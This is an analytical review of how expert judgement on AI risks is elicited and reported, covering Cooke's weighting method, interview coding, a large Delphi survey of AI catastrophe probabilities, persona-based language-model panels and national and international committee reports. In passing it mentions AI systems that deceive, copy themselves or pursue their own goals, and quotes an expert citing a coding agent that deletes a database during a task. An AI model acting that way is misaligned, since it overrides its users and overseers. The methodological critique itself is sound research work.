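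D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The accuracy score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. An expert with the ideal pattern has a D of 0 and a score of 1. An overconfident expert whose four bands contain four, six, six and four true values has a D of 12.4 and a score of about 0.006.

A second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Even if the overconfident expert has twice the informativeness score of the calibrated one, her weight is only about 1%, so narrow ranges cannot make up for being wrong too often.

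Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They set the experts' weights using about 80% of the questions in each study and tested those weights on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, mainly because its ranges were narrower. This is better evidence than most elicitation methods have, although it comes from the method's inventor and shows only that skill carries over from some test questions to others. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

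The biggest obstacle to using Cooke's method for AI risks is writing the test questions. A question about *Salmonella* in beef requires much the same knowledge as a question about how people catch it. An AI researcher could be asked to estimate unpublished test results, but doing this well may be weak evidence that she can predict what terrorists or governments will do. Published results are unsuitable because experts may remember them. To find out whether an expert can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, researchers would also need hundreds of comparable cases with known outcomes, and there are none for AI catastrophes. Cooke's method could therefore help with the trial of novices, especially if similar trials had unpublished results, but hardly at all with the probability of catastrophe.

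### Biases in interviews

Interviewers can influence answers by what they ask and in what order. Field and colleagues asked participants whether they had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI improves itself far beyond human ability, and described it to those who had not. They later asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion. Morgan warns that adding detail to a scenario tends to make it seem more probable. Discussing the scenario after the open questions would be safer.

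Challenges in a formal interview can also cue the expert's answers. In Morgan's airport example, the colleague says he now knows that Morgan will push him, and he answers the next question with a range. Interviewers should therefore challenge low and high values equally hard.

The analyst then has to sort what people said into categories, which is called coding. Field and colleagues report that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced research systems for internal use. But in their chart of deployment predictions, only half of the 20 participants with clear answers expected companies to keep such models internal. The figures probably differ in how they treat conditional answers, such as "it depends on the company". One author developed the themes alone and the AI model Claude sorted the answers for the charts, so the study did not measure whether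 two people would have coded the interviews the same way. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) used independent coding of its interviews by two additional authors to refine its categories.

Theme counts are also easy to misread. If six of 25 people mention a danger in loosely structured interviews, the other 19 may agree without having thought to mention it. Summaries can also give a theme too much prominence. In their abstract, Field and colleagues list concentration of power among the most frequently raised concerns, but they record it in only six interviews, far fewer than the two worries described above.

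Selective quotation is harder to detect, because readers can't tell whether a striking remark represents the view of one person or twenty. Saeri and colleagues published the four criteria they used to choose excerpts from their experts' written comments. Each excerpt had to reflect a pattern among several experts, add distinct reasoning, name something concrete and be clear. Interviewers could use the same criteria and state how many participants expressed each quoted view.

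Small samples can miss entire points of view. If 10% of a field holds a view, there is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that none of six randomly chosen experts holds it. With 25 experts, the chance is 7%. Samples are also rarely random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through referrals and professional contacts, including some from the AI safety programme that funded the study. Their result of 20 out of 25 is therefore a poor estimate of opinion among AI researchers, and they do not claim to have measured a consensus. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses its six interviews only to illustrate ideas from the literature.

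Interviewees need confidentiality to speak candidly, especially company staff who might criticise their employer. Field and colleagues removed names and let participants review their quotations before publication. This review guards against misquotation, but it also lets participants withdraw their frankest remarks. An appendix still gives one doctoral student's university, which could help colleagues guess who the student was. The researchers also promised to delete the anonymised transcripts when the project ended, after which no other team can check the coding.

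Zickfeld and colleagues published the names of their 12 experts but labelled the answers only with randomly assigned numbers. An expert's colleagues may still recognise their answers if their views are well known. Researchers who interview experts about AI could also ask them for permission to store anonymised transcripts in a restricted archive, where a second team could recode them.

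## Delphi studies of AI risks and AI governance

Interviews can explain why experts disagree, but a dozen of them show little about how common each view is. To compare opinions on many risks at once, Saeri and colleagues polled 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Their most quoted result is that, for 18 of 24 AI risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10%. These averages are weak evidence of how likely catastrophes are, partly for reasons the researchers themselves give.

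### Who took part

The core team worked at the University of Queensland and the MIT FutureTech research group. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the data or the analysis. Many panel members accepted an offer of authorship, so the paper has 188 authors, including two bank employees. Readers can therefore identify a large part of the panel, but not who gave which answer.

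Experts qualified if they had two years of experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The team emailed people in a database it had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a form for volunteers and approached professional networks. It could track responses only for the first two routes, through which 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so, about 40% of the panel, seem to have come through the form and the networks, for which the response rate is unknown. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may worry more about AI than other experts do, but they do not compare the two groups' answers to show how much this affected the results.

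Of the 227 people who reported an employer, nine worked at a company developing the most advanced AI models and 102 at a university. Of the 211 who reported a region, 79% were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa. The panel therefore mainly reflects the views of Western researchers outside the leading companies.

Each expert chose the risks they knew about and rated only those. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The experts selected risks 2,296 times in total, so the average expert claimed relevant knowledge of more than eight of the 24 risks. Few people are specialists in eight subjects as different as fraud, discrimination and weapons, so some of these ratings probably reflect general familiarity rather than specialist knowledge.

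Of the 272 experts on the panel, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The number of raters given for each risk is also 272, which suggests that the results include the last answers of the 58 who left. If so, the panel would not look more united just because dissenters dropped out.

### What the experts had to estimate

For each risk, experts distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The researchers defined each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

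| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
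| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that cannot be undone |

Suppose an expert gives 5, 15, 35, 30 and 15 points to severity levels 1 to 5. Her probability of catastrophe (level 5) is 15%, and her average severity is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.35. The study ranks risks by the panel's mean severity, but the headline is based only on the points experts gave to level 5.

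Experts did this twice for each risk, once under each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no protections specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the second description short because they feared that details, such as a percentage of national income, would anchor the answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

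Experts also rated how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 industries were to each risk, and how responsible each type of actor was for addressing it. Including the two severity questions, experts were asked for 38 numbers per risk, or about 320 if they rated eight or nine risks. They could answer "don't know" to the questions on vulnerability and responsibility, but given the workload, it is doubtful that they thought carefully about every answer. Saeri and colleagues say that dividing the risks more finely would have overburdened the panel.

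### What the experts saw between rounds

From the second round on, the researchers gave experts histograms of the group's answers, other members' anonymized comments, and summaries of those comments. A language model wrote at least some of the summaries. The example in the supplement, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, is labelled as AI-generated and appears above a list of 12 comments. According to this summary, some experts doubted AI could have goals at all. One panel member quoted this passage and objected that a coding agent is already pursuing a goal its user does not share when it deletes a database while completing a task. Experts could check whether the summaries were fair by reading the original comments.

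Experts may have received feedback on their severity estimates only once. The methods section describes feedback in both the second and third rounds, but the supplement labels its example of severity feedback as coming only from round three, while it labels its example of vulnerability feedback as coming from rounds two and three. If so, experts had fewer chances to revise their probabilities of catastrophe than the term "three-round study" implies.

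In later rounds, the questionnaire also filled in each person's earlier answers. This saved time, but a busy expert could keep an answer without reading any feedback. Stable answers are therefore weak evidence that the experts found the other side's arguments unconvincing.

Saeri and colleagues made their data public, but neither the paper nor its supplements report the first-round averages, the share of experts who changed an answer or the direction of the changes. The only published evidence of change between rounds is in the experts' comments. One expert had rated schools and universities as minimally vulnerable to failures involving several AI systems. After reading other members' comments about tutoring and grading software, the expert raised the rating by two steps to "highly vulnerable". Another gave higher severity ratings to competition between developers after considering how pressure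 to release products could lead companies to neglect safety.

Other experts resisted the majority. One continued to rate governments and regulators as only "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that judges are not responsible for the crimes they punish. Another raised several ratings for overreliance on AI, even though the rest of the panel had given low ones, because people become too trusting of systems that are nearly always right. That expert moved away from the group, so conformity cannot explain the change. But the researchers chose these comments partly because they were clear and concrete, and experts who followed the majority without a good reason had little incentive to write about it. The comments therefore show that some experts learned from the exchange, but they don't establish how many did.

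### The main results

The table gives the panel's average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest mean severity. The last column comes from the paper's text, which gives no exact figure for false information.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
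| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | Between 5 and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems.

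The order of the five risks means little, because three have the same mean severity and only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. Ranking by the probability of catastrophe would give a different list. That probability is about 17% for AI systems pursuing their own goals, which is higher than for false information, but this risk is not in the top five because its mean severity is lower.

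The intervals were calculated by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing experts at random from the panel and recalculating the average. They show how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, but not whether such experts, as a group, are too worried or too relaxed. Even so, the interval for false information extends below 10%, so a new panel recruited in the same way might not have counted it among the 18.

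Under pragmatic mitigations, the average probability of catastrophe fell for every risk but stayed at 5% or more. Five risks remained above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. The average for environmental harm comes from only 34 raters. If their answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 19%, so the true average for such experts might not be above 10%.

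The drop between scenarios is also weaker evidence for the value of regulation than it may seem. The same people answered both questions and knew that the second assumed more protection, so they were almost certain to give lower numbers. One panel member wondered how much bias was involved in shifting an answer by a round figure such as 5 or 10 points. Saeri and colleagues add that the highest probabilities had the most room to fall, and that their design cannot separate this effect from a belief that some risks are easier to reduce.

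The pattern was clearer for vulnerability and responsibility. Experts rated AI users and the people affected by AI decisions as the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all risks. They assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They saw information, finance and national security as the most exposed industries.

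A final question asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had rated them. The experts did not agree on a list of priorities. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

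### Three versions of the agreement rule

The paper defines consensus on vulnerability and responsibility in three different ways. All three definitions require at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median. In the methods section, more than 60% of ratings must also be exactly on the median, while in the supplement on design decisions the threshold is more than 50%. The figure captions include only the 90% requirement.

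Suppose 100 experts rate an actor's vulnerability, and 5 give a 2, 30 give a 3, 45 give a 4 and 20 give a 5. The median is 4, and 95% of ratings are within a point of it. This is consensus by the definition in the captions, but not by those in the supplement or the methods section. If ten of the experts who gave a 3 had given a 4 instead, 55% of ratings would be on the median. This would be consensus by the supplement's definition, but still not by the one in the methods section.

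The choice of rule affects one of the study's main findings, that experts agreed mostly at the extremes. Their ratings met the rule for agreement in 81% of cases with a median vulnerability of 5, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. If the median is 5, at least half the experts must have chosen 5, because the scale goes no higher. The ratings then almost automatically meet an extra requirement that 50% of experts choose the median, and 60% is not much harder to reach. With a median of 3, ratings can be spread on both sides, and far fewer experts may have chosen 3 itself.

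Both stricter versions therefore favour consensus at the top of the scale. The version in the captions does not, since it accepts three ratings around a median of 3 but only two around a median of 5. If the researchers used the captions' version, the contrast between 81% and 14% reflects real disagreement about middling cases, but if they used a stricter one, the rule itself produced part of the contrast. A corrected paper should state which rule produced the figures.

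### What a skewed average conceals

The headline figures are means, and the published intervals indicate how much a minority of very high estimates may have raised them. A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean. With 120 raters, the interval for dangerous capabilities implies that individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the mean of 21.5%. Since no estimate can be below zero, a spread this wide must come from a long tail of high estimates.

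For example, suppose 90 experts answered 6% and 30 answered 68%. The mean would be 21.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 16.7% to 26.3%, almost the same as the published one. But the median would be 6%, and no expert would have given an answer close to 21.5%. The real answers were surely more varied, but the example shows that the published mean and interval are compatible with a panel in which most experts put the risk well below 10%. The paper should have given the median probability and quartiles for each risk alongside the mean.

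Saeri and colleagues argue that asking experts for a single severity rating, rather than a full distribution, would have hidden each expert's uncertainty. That is a good reason to collect distributions, but it does not justify reporting only their average.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity & Concern*, a chart guide on the project's website, incorrectly describes the bars as showing the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". The experts divided points among five levels, so 21.5% is the average probability they gave to a catastrophic outcome. The share who considered catastrophe the most likely outcome could be much higher or lower.

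### A catastrophe that may already have happened

A loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, is enough to count as a "catastrophe", though many readers will associate the word with a million deaths. It is unclear from the published scale whether the loss must come from a single event or can build up over five years. In three comments in the supplement, one or more experts argue that online scams and AI-assisted cyberattacks already exceed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years.

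An expert who reads the scale this way would consider a catastrophe from fraud by 2030 almost certain. Another expert may imagine a sudden disaster that kills a million people and answer 1%. Their average of about 50% would combine answers to two different questions. Feedback between rounds could have exposed the difference, but the final results do not show which kind of harm each expert had in mind.

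Experts also disagreed about what to compare the harm with. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the damage would reach $100 billion even if AI made society richer overall. Another asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm that would not have happened without it. An AI system that denies some patients a kidney transplant causes deaths, but the cheaper formula or costlier blood test that doctors would have used instead might also cause deaths.

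The threshold was originally $10 billion. Experts in the pilot said this was too low because some existing risks already caused more damage than that each year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belonged to no level. One panel member asked which level to choose for such a loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap but considered a sixth level too much extra work for the experts. Extending "severe" to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level.

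They also concede that some kinds of catastrophe are easier to picture than others and that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks above or below 10%. They propose a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale. It would be simpler to ask about deaths, financial losses and political harm separately. Each answer would then have a clear meaning, but the questionnaire would have to be longer or cover fewer risks.

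AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer, shows how much the scale shaped the results. None of the ten kinds of harm included harm to AI systems, so the researchers told experts to adapt the column on human rights, which many found difficult. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but thought that if such systems could suffer, the harm might far exceed that of all factory farming. The researchers left AI welfare out of the main figures and warned against reading its ratings as a judgment of its importance. But they still count it when they claim that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

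### Specialists, overlapping risks and the missing total

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that letting experts rate their own subjects could inflate the probabilities, since people may study a danger because it worries them. They argue that generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to compare 24 technical risks, but accept that forecasters might give better-calibrated probabilities.

The question about top concerns partly tests whether specialists were preoccupied with their own subject. About 59 of the 272 experts put dangerous capabilities in their top three, while 120 had claimed knowledge of the subject, so at least about half of those 120 left it out. Specialists may still have overestimated its dangers. A better test would have been to ask a random part of the panel to rate risks outside their expertise as well. If specialists gave much higher probabilities than other experts,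 the sponsor would know that the choice of raters mattered, though not which group was right.

The headline finding is also easy to misread as a statement about AI as a whole. The University of Queensland (2026) wrote in a press release that the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. The researchers did not ask the experts for that probability, and they warn in a footnote that the 18 figures do not establish it.

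If all the averages are right, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 21.5% or more, because it cannot be lower than the probability of the most likely one. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the risks are far from independent, and one event can belong to several categories. If an AI model helped someone build a biological weapon, the disaster could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, as the paper notes.

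Some of the risk categories cause others. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that competition between developers is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a low probability because its consequences belonged under other headings. Both approaches are reasonable, but they produce very different probabilities. Before asking for estimates, organisers should decide whether to count harms under their original cause, their immediate cause or both.

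A study can give policymakers an overall figure by adding one question about the probability of at least one catastrophe of any kind. The answer could also be used to check an expert's other answers, since it must be at least as high as any of them.

### From a panel average to an intolerable risk

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk governance systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. They cite two American documents on dam safety. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, on the project's website, makes the same argument and adds that such a risk would trigger mandatory protections.

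The comparison is weaker than it sounds because dam engineers can draw on past failures and physical models, and their guidelines mainly cover deaths. The Delphi figures are averages of personal beliefs about a category that also includes financial losses. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe 10% as a convenient reference level for comparing risks and "not an objective threshold", which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a limit of tolerability.

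They also reply that their averages are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, citing a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That event has a much lower threshold for deaths than theirs and a higher one for money, and a factor of ten is a wide margin, equal to the difference between 2% and 20%.

The three policy recommendations on the website (stronger protections, enforceable rules and international coordination) are the researchers' own, although the website presents them as implications that "experts point to". The panel did assign most responsibility to developers and governments, and some members called for regulation in their comments. But the researchers did not ask the panel which measures would work, what they would cost or which ones governments should adopt, so readers should judge the recommendations on the arguments for them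 rather than on the size of the panel.

The true risks could still be 10% or higher. The study is useful for identifying dangers that many specialists take seriously and for collecting their reasons. Few of the participants worked at the leading AI companies, so it also shows that concern extends well beyond them. A government could use the study to decide which risks to investigate first, but should not use the 21.5% figure in a cost-benefit calculation.

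### A policy Delphi on European AI governance

Better questions would not have resolved all of the panel's disagreements. On job losses, one expert argued that companies that adopt AI, rather than those that develop it, should look after displaced workers, since nobody expects makers of solar panels to support coal miners. Another blamed the cloud companies that allocate computing power to large clients. On bias in AI systems, one expert put more responsibility on users and compared developers to knife makers, while others thought that developers and cloud providers controlled the most important choices. More evidence might narrow these disputes, but they are largely about moral obligations.

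A policy Delphi is designed for such questions. Murray Turoff, an American researcher who introduced this variant in 1970, wanted it to produce the strongest arguments for opposing policies. The organisers recruit people with different interests and ask them to rate each option separately for desirability and feasibility, usually on a scale without a neutral midpoint. They then ask for the reasons behind the largest disagreements and share these with the panel. The process produces the best case for and against each option, and the panel does not have to reach agreement for it to succeed.

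Ojanen and colleagues applied this approach to European AI governance in a study published in December 2025. A policy Delphi suits this subject because European rules have to reconcile the interests of companies, national governments and people affected by AI, which may want different things even when they agree on the facts.

The separate ratings matter because a single question about support may not show what experts disagree about. Suppose five out of ten experts support a European licence for the most capable AI models. If the other five think the licence is desirable but impossible to enforce, a study of inspection methods might bring the two sides together. If they think it is enforceable but would give large companies an unfair advantage, that study would waste money, and officials should look at exemptions for smaller developers instead. An ordinary Delphi that reported only the level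 of support would show 50% in both cases.

A policy Delphi cannot settle which position is right. It also cannot show how popular each position is, because the organisers recruit people to represent opposing views. The organisers have as much power over the summaries as they would in any other Delphi study, and a weak summary of one side's case does more damage here because the arguments are the main product. One safeguard is to let supporters of each option approve the summary of their own arguments before the rest of the panel sees it.

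### Language models as panel members

Saeri and colleagues used a language model to help summarise what people had written. *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026) goes further and replaces the experts themselves with language models given different personas. For instance, an organiser might instruct one copy of a model to answer as a virologist, another as a cybersecurity engineer and a third as an economist. Each copy gives an estimate and a rationale, reads the others' answers and revises its own.

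Fatigue and dropout don't affect such a panel, and it can answer hundreds of questions in the time a human expert needs for a few. Organisers can also rerun it with a single change, such as hiding the median or rewording a threshold, to see how much the procedure affects the answers. With human experts, this would require a new panel for each version.

The main doubt is whether the panel members make independent errors. Copies of one model learned from the same text, so they can all repeat a false claim that was common in it, whatever profession the organiser assigns them. A persona changes which considerations a model emphasises, but it does not give the model a virologist's laboratory experience or a company engineer's unpublished test results. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same public text.

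The effect can be large. By the earlier formula for shared errors, averaging n members whose errors have correlation r is as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) members with unrelated errors. Twelve human experts with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore equivalent to 2.8 members with unrelated errors, while 12 personas with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.2. Adding more personas with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1.25. These correlations are illustrative, but organisers can estimate the real one from questions whose answers become known later.

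To do so, they divide the average squared error of the panel's mean by the average squared error of its individual members. If members' errors are similar in size and this ratio is Q, the correlation is approximately

r = (Q − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n).

For 12 personas and a ratio of 0.82, r is 0.80; a ratio of 0.36 would give an r of 0.30. The calculation counts any bias that affects the whole panel as shared error, which is what a sponsor needs to know. The test questions must concern results that were not public when the developers trained the models, because otherwise the models may reproduce answers from their training data.

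Even a low correlation on such questions would not prove that the panel can forecast catastrophes, for which there is no comparable test. Close agreement with a human panel would not prove this either, because the models may have learned the experts' published opinions, including their mistakes.

The spread of answers is also hard to interpret. If an organiser tells one persona to be cautious and another to be sceptical, their estimates will probably differ because of those instructions. A wide interquartile range may then reflect the organiser's choice of personas, and convergence in the second round may only reflect the models' tendency to agree with whatever they read. Organisers should therefore run the same questions without personas and with several differently worded sets of them. If the median changes from 3% to 15% when only the persona descriptions change, it is not a reliable estimate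 of the risk.

The models also create a conflict of interest, because they come from companies that would gain or lose from regulation. How a company trains its model could affect how the model describes AI's dangers. Using models from several developers would help, but it would not remove an interest that all the developers share.

For now, language models are better suited to preparing a Delphi study than to replacing its panel. An organiser could ask several models to complete a draft questionnaire and explain how they understood each question. This might well have revealed the missing level between $10 billion and $100 billion before 272 people had to work around it.

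## Committee and panel reports on AI risks

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel gave an average probability of 21% that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. Four expert groups that reported on AI risks in 2025 and 2026 gave no such figure of their own and mostly described what AI systems could already do and where evidence was lacking. Readers can check these claims sooner than a forecast for 2030, and some are already out of date.

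### The Academies' study of AI and biosecurity

President Biden requested this consensus study in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and the Department of Defense sponsored it. The National Academies had to assess how AI could increase biological risks, how it could reduce them, and how training AI models on the government's own biological data could affect national security. The study was to focus on infectious threats that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, and to recommend what to do about them.

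The committee had 12 members, including two co-chairs. On 21 June 2024, officials from the Department of Defense, the National Security Council and the White House science office told it in a public briefing that they wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks. Three public meetings followed between August and October, on subjects such as how pathogens cause disease and what biological data exist. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) came out in March 2025, about 16 months after the order. By then, the administration that had requested the report had left office, and President Trump had revoked the order in January.

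The committee examined AI tools trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It considered general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude only as possible future assistants for people using the biological tools. The National Academies state that the committee saw no classified information and did not intend the report as a threat assessment. The committee could therefore judge what a tool can design, but not who might want to use it.

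The first limit became more important after publication. The Academies' report contains little about novices using chatbots, but according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new general-purpose models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

### What the committee found, and what has held

The committee asked what AI adds to what people could do without it. It asked this about three design tasks, from simple molecules to whole viruses, and checked whether anyone had the data to train a model for each. AlphaFold's developers had about 200,000 known protein structures to train it on, but the committee knew of no comparable data for designing a virus.

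| Question | Finding in March 2025 | Main evidence | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI tools design toxins? | Yes, but the harm would probably be local | Tools that already design proteins | Has held |
| Can they make existing pathogens more harmful? | They may predict some relevant features | Too little data on complex biological interactions | Unsettled |
| Can they design a new virus? | No available tool can | No known data for training one | Overtaken for simple viruses that infect bacteria |
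| Do they remove the obstacles to making a design in the laboratory? | Not necessarily | Somebody still has to build and test it | Has largely held |

The committee added that AI-designed toxins might escape the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Some screening software missed AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins but caught most of them after an update. The test was done only on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cites a similar warning from an official standards agency that current screening could miss AI-designed sequences.

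On 5 November 2026 the White House announced that recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which have to check customers and orders. This addresses a weakness the committee had pointed out. But many other experts had called for screening, and the Congressional Research Service does not mention the Academies' report in its account of the policy, so it is hard to say how much the report contributed.

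The committee had claimed that no tool could design a virus, citing a lack of data. About six months later, in September 2025, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that AI models had produced complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked, so the lack of data had not prevented the design of a simple virus. The researchers used a well-known bacteriophage as a guide, and bacteriophages are much simpler than the viruses that cause pandemics. AI may still be unable to design a pandemic virus, but the committee's claim covered all viruses.

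Evidence on the other two findings is less direct. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) states that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. That statement concerns people's skills, so it does not show how well models can predict what makes a pathogen harmful. On laboratory work, the Congressional Research Service notes that AI designs still have to be physically produced and tested. It also describes automated laboratories that run experiments with little or no human participation, a development that the committee had said could weaken this barrier.

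### Advice designed to outlast the findings

The committee expected its findings to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance which scientific developments should trigger a new assessment. For example, if researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and disease severity, officials should test whether AI models can exploit those links. If a model "could predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", they should assess the risk of weapons.

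A government that followed this advice would have had reason to begin an assessment in September 2025. But officials could have argued about the word "predictably", because only about one design in 19 had worked and the committee had advised the government to set thresholds without specifying a success rate or any other threshold itself. The committee also addressed the recommendation jointly to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed and gave a new mission in June 2025.

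### A rapid consultation on AI and cybersecurity

The Academies used their faster format for *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), released on 24 June 2026. Two of its three authors work at universities, and the third is a consultant who used to work at Microsoft. A family fund paid for the report through an Academies programme for urgent questions.

The Academies' project page gives no start date. Nadya Bliss says in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, appeared while the authors were working. Anthropic published its technical account of Mythos on 7 April, so the consultation probably took more than two months.

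The authors expect AI to favour attackers at first and perhaps defenders later. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to protect everything. AI can also speed up an attacker's work, such as finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, more easily than a defender's, because defenders must check alerts, coordinate several teams and install fixes without interrupting services. But defenders know their own systems better than attackers do, and in the long run AI could help them search those systems continuously for flaws.

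This argument is plausible, but it does not measure who is winning. The National Academies document acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to evaluate how well AI systems attack or defend. It draws on technical literature, its authors' expertise, advice from five named outsiders and a discussion at an Academies forum. Five reviewers commented on a draft but, as with the consultation on state and local government, the National Academies did not ask them to endorse it.

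The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because the authors do not say when the "near term" ends. When ASU News asked how long defenders would need to catch up, Bliss answered that it depended on coordination, incentives and investment. If attackers still have the advantage in 2030, the authors could say the near term has lasted longer than they hoped. The forecast would have been testable if it had included a date and a measure, such as the median time between a flaw's discovery and its first use in an attack.

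Some evidence already shows large gains for defenders. The United Nations panel reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The forecast could still be right, because fixes protect only people who install them and attackers can use similar models to find flaws. Judging who benefits overall requires data on both attackers and defenders.

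The statement of task in the National Academies document rules out formal recommendations, as is usual for the format, but also asks what steps governments and companies might take. The document comes close to giving advice when it says that the baseline level of cybersecurity across society "must rise", a statement that appears at the top of the Academies' press release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026). It also says that restricting access to the most capable models could gain time but probably would not work for long. Officials can use these arguments, but should attribute them to the three experts who wrote the document and not to the Academies.

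### The International AI Safety Report

Governments launched this report at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before a summit in France, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

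Bengio leads the team of writers, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are the lead writers of the 2026 edition. More than 30 governments, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominate experts to an advisory panel. These advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish. Governments can therefore raise objections through the panel, but the text does not need their line-by-line approval, unlike the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

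Even so, the sponsor has a role in the work that it would not have at the Academies. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, run the secretariat with staff of Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. This does not show that the British government influenced the text.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for handling disagreement. Writers should try to reach consensus and explain where and why experts in the field disagree, and they may note dissenting views that remain. The January 2025 edition applied these rules to the possibility of people losing control of AI systems, reporting that some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it serious enough to deserve attention.

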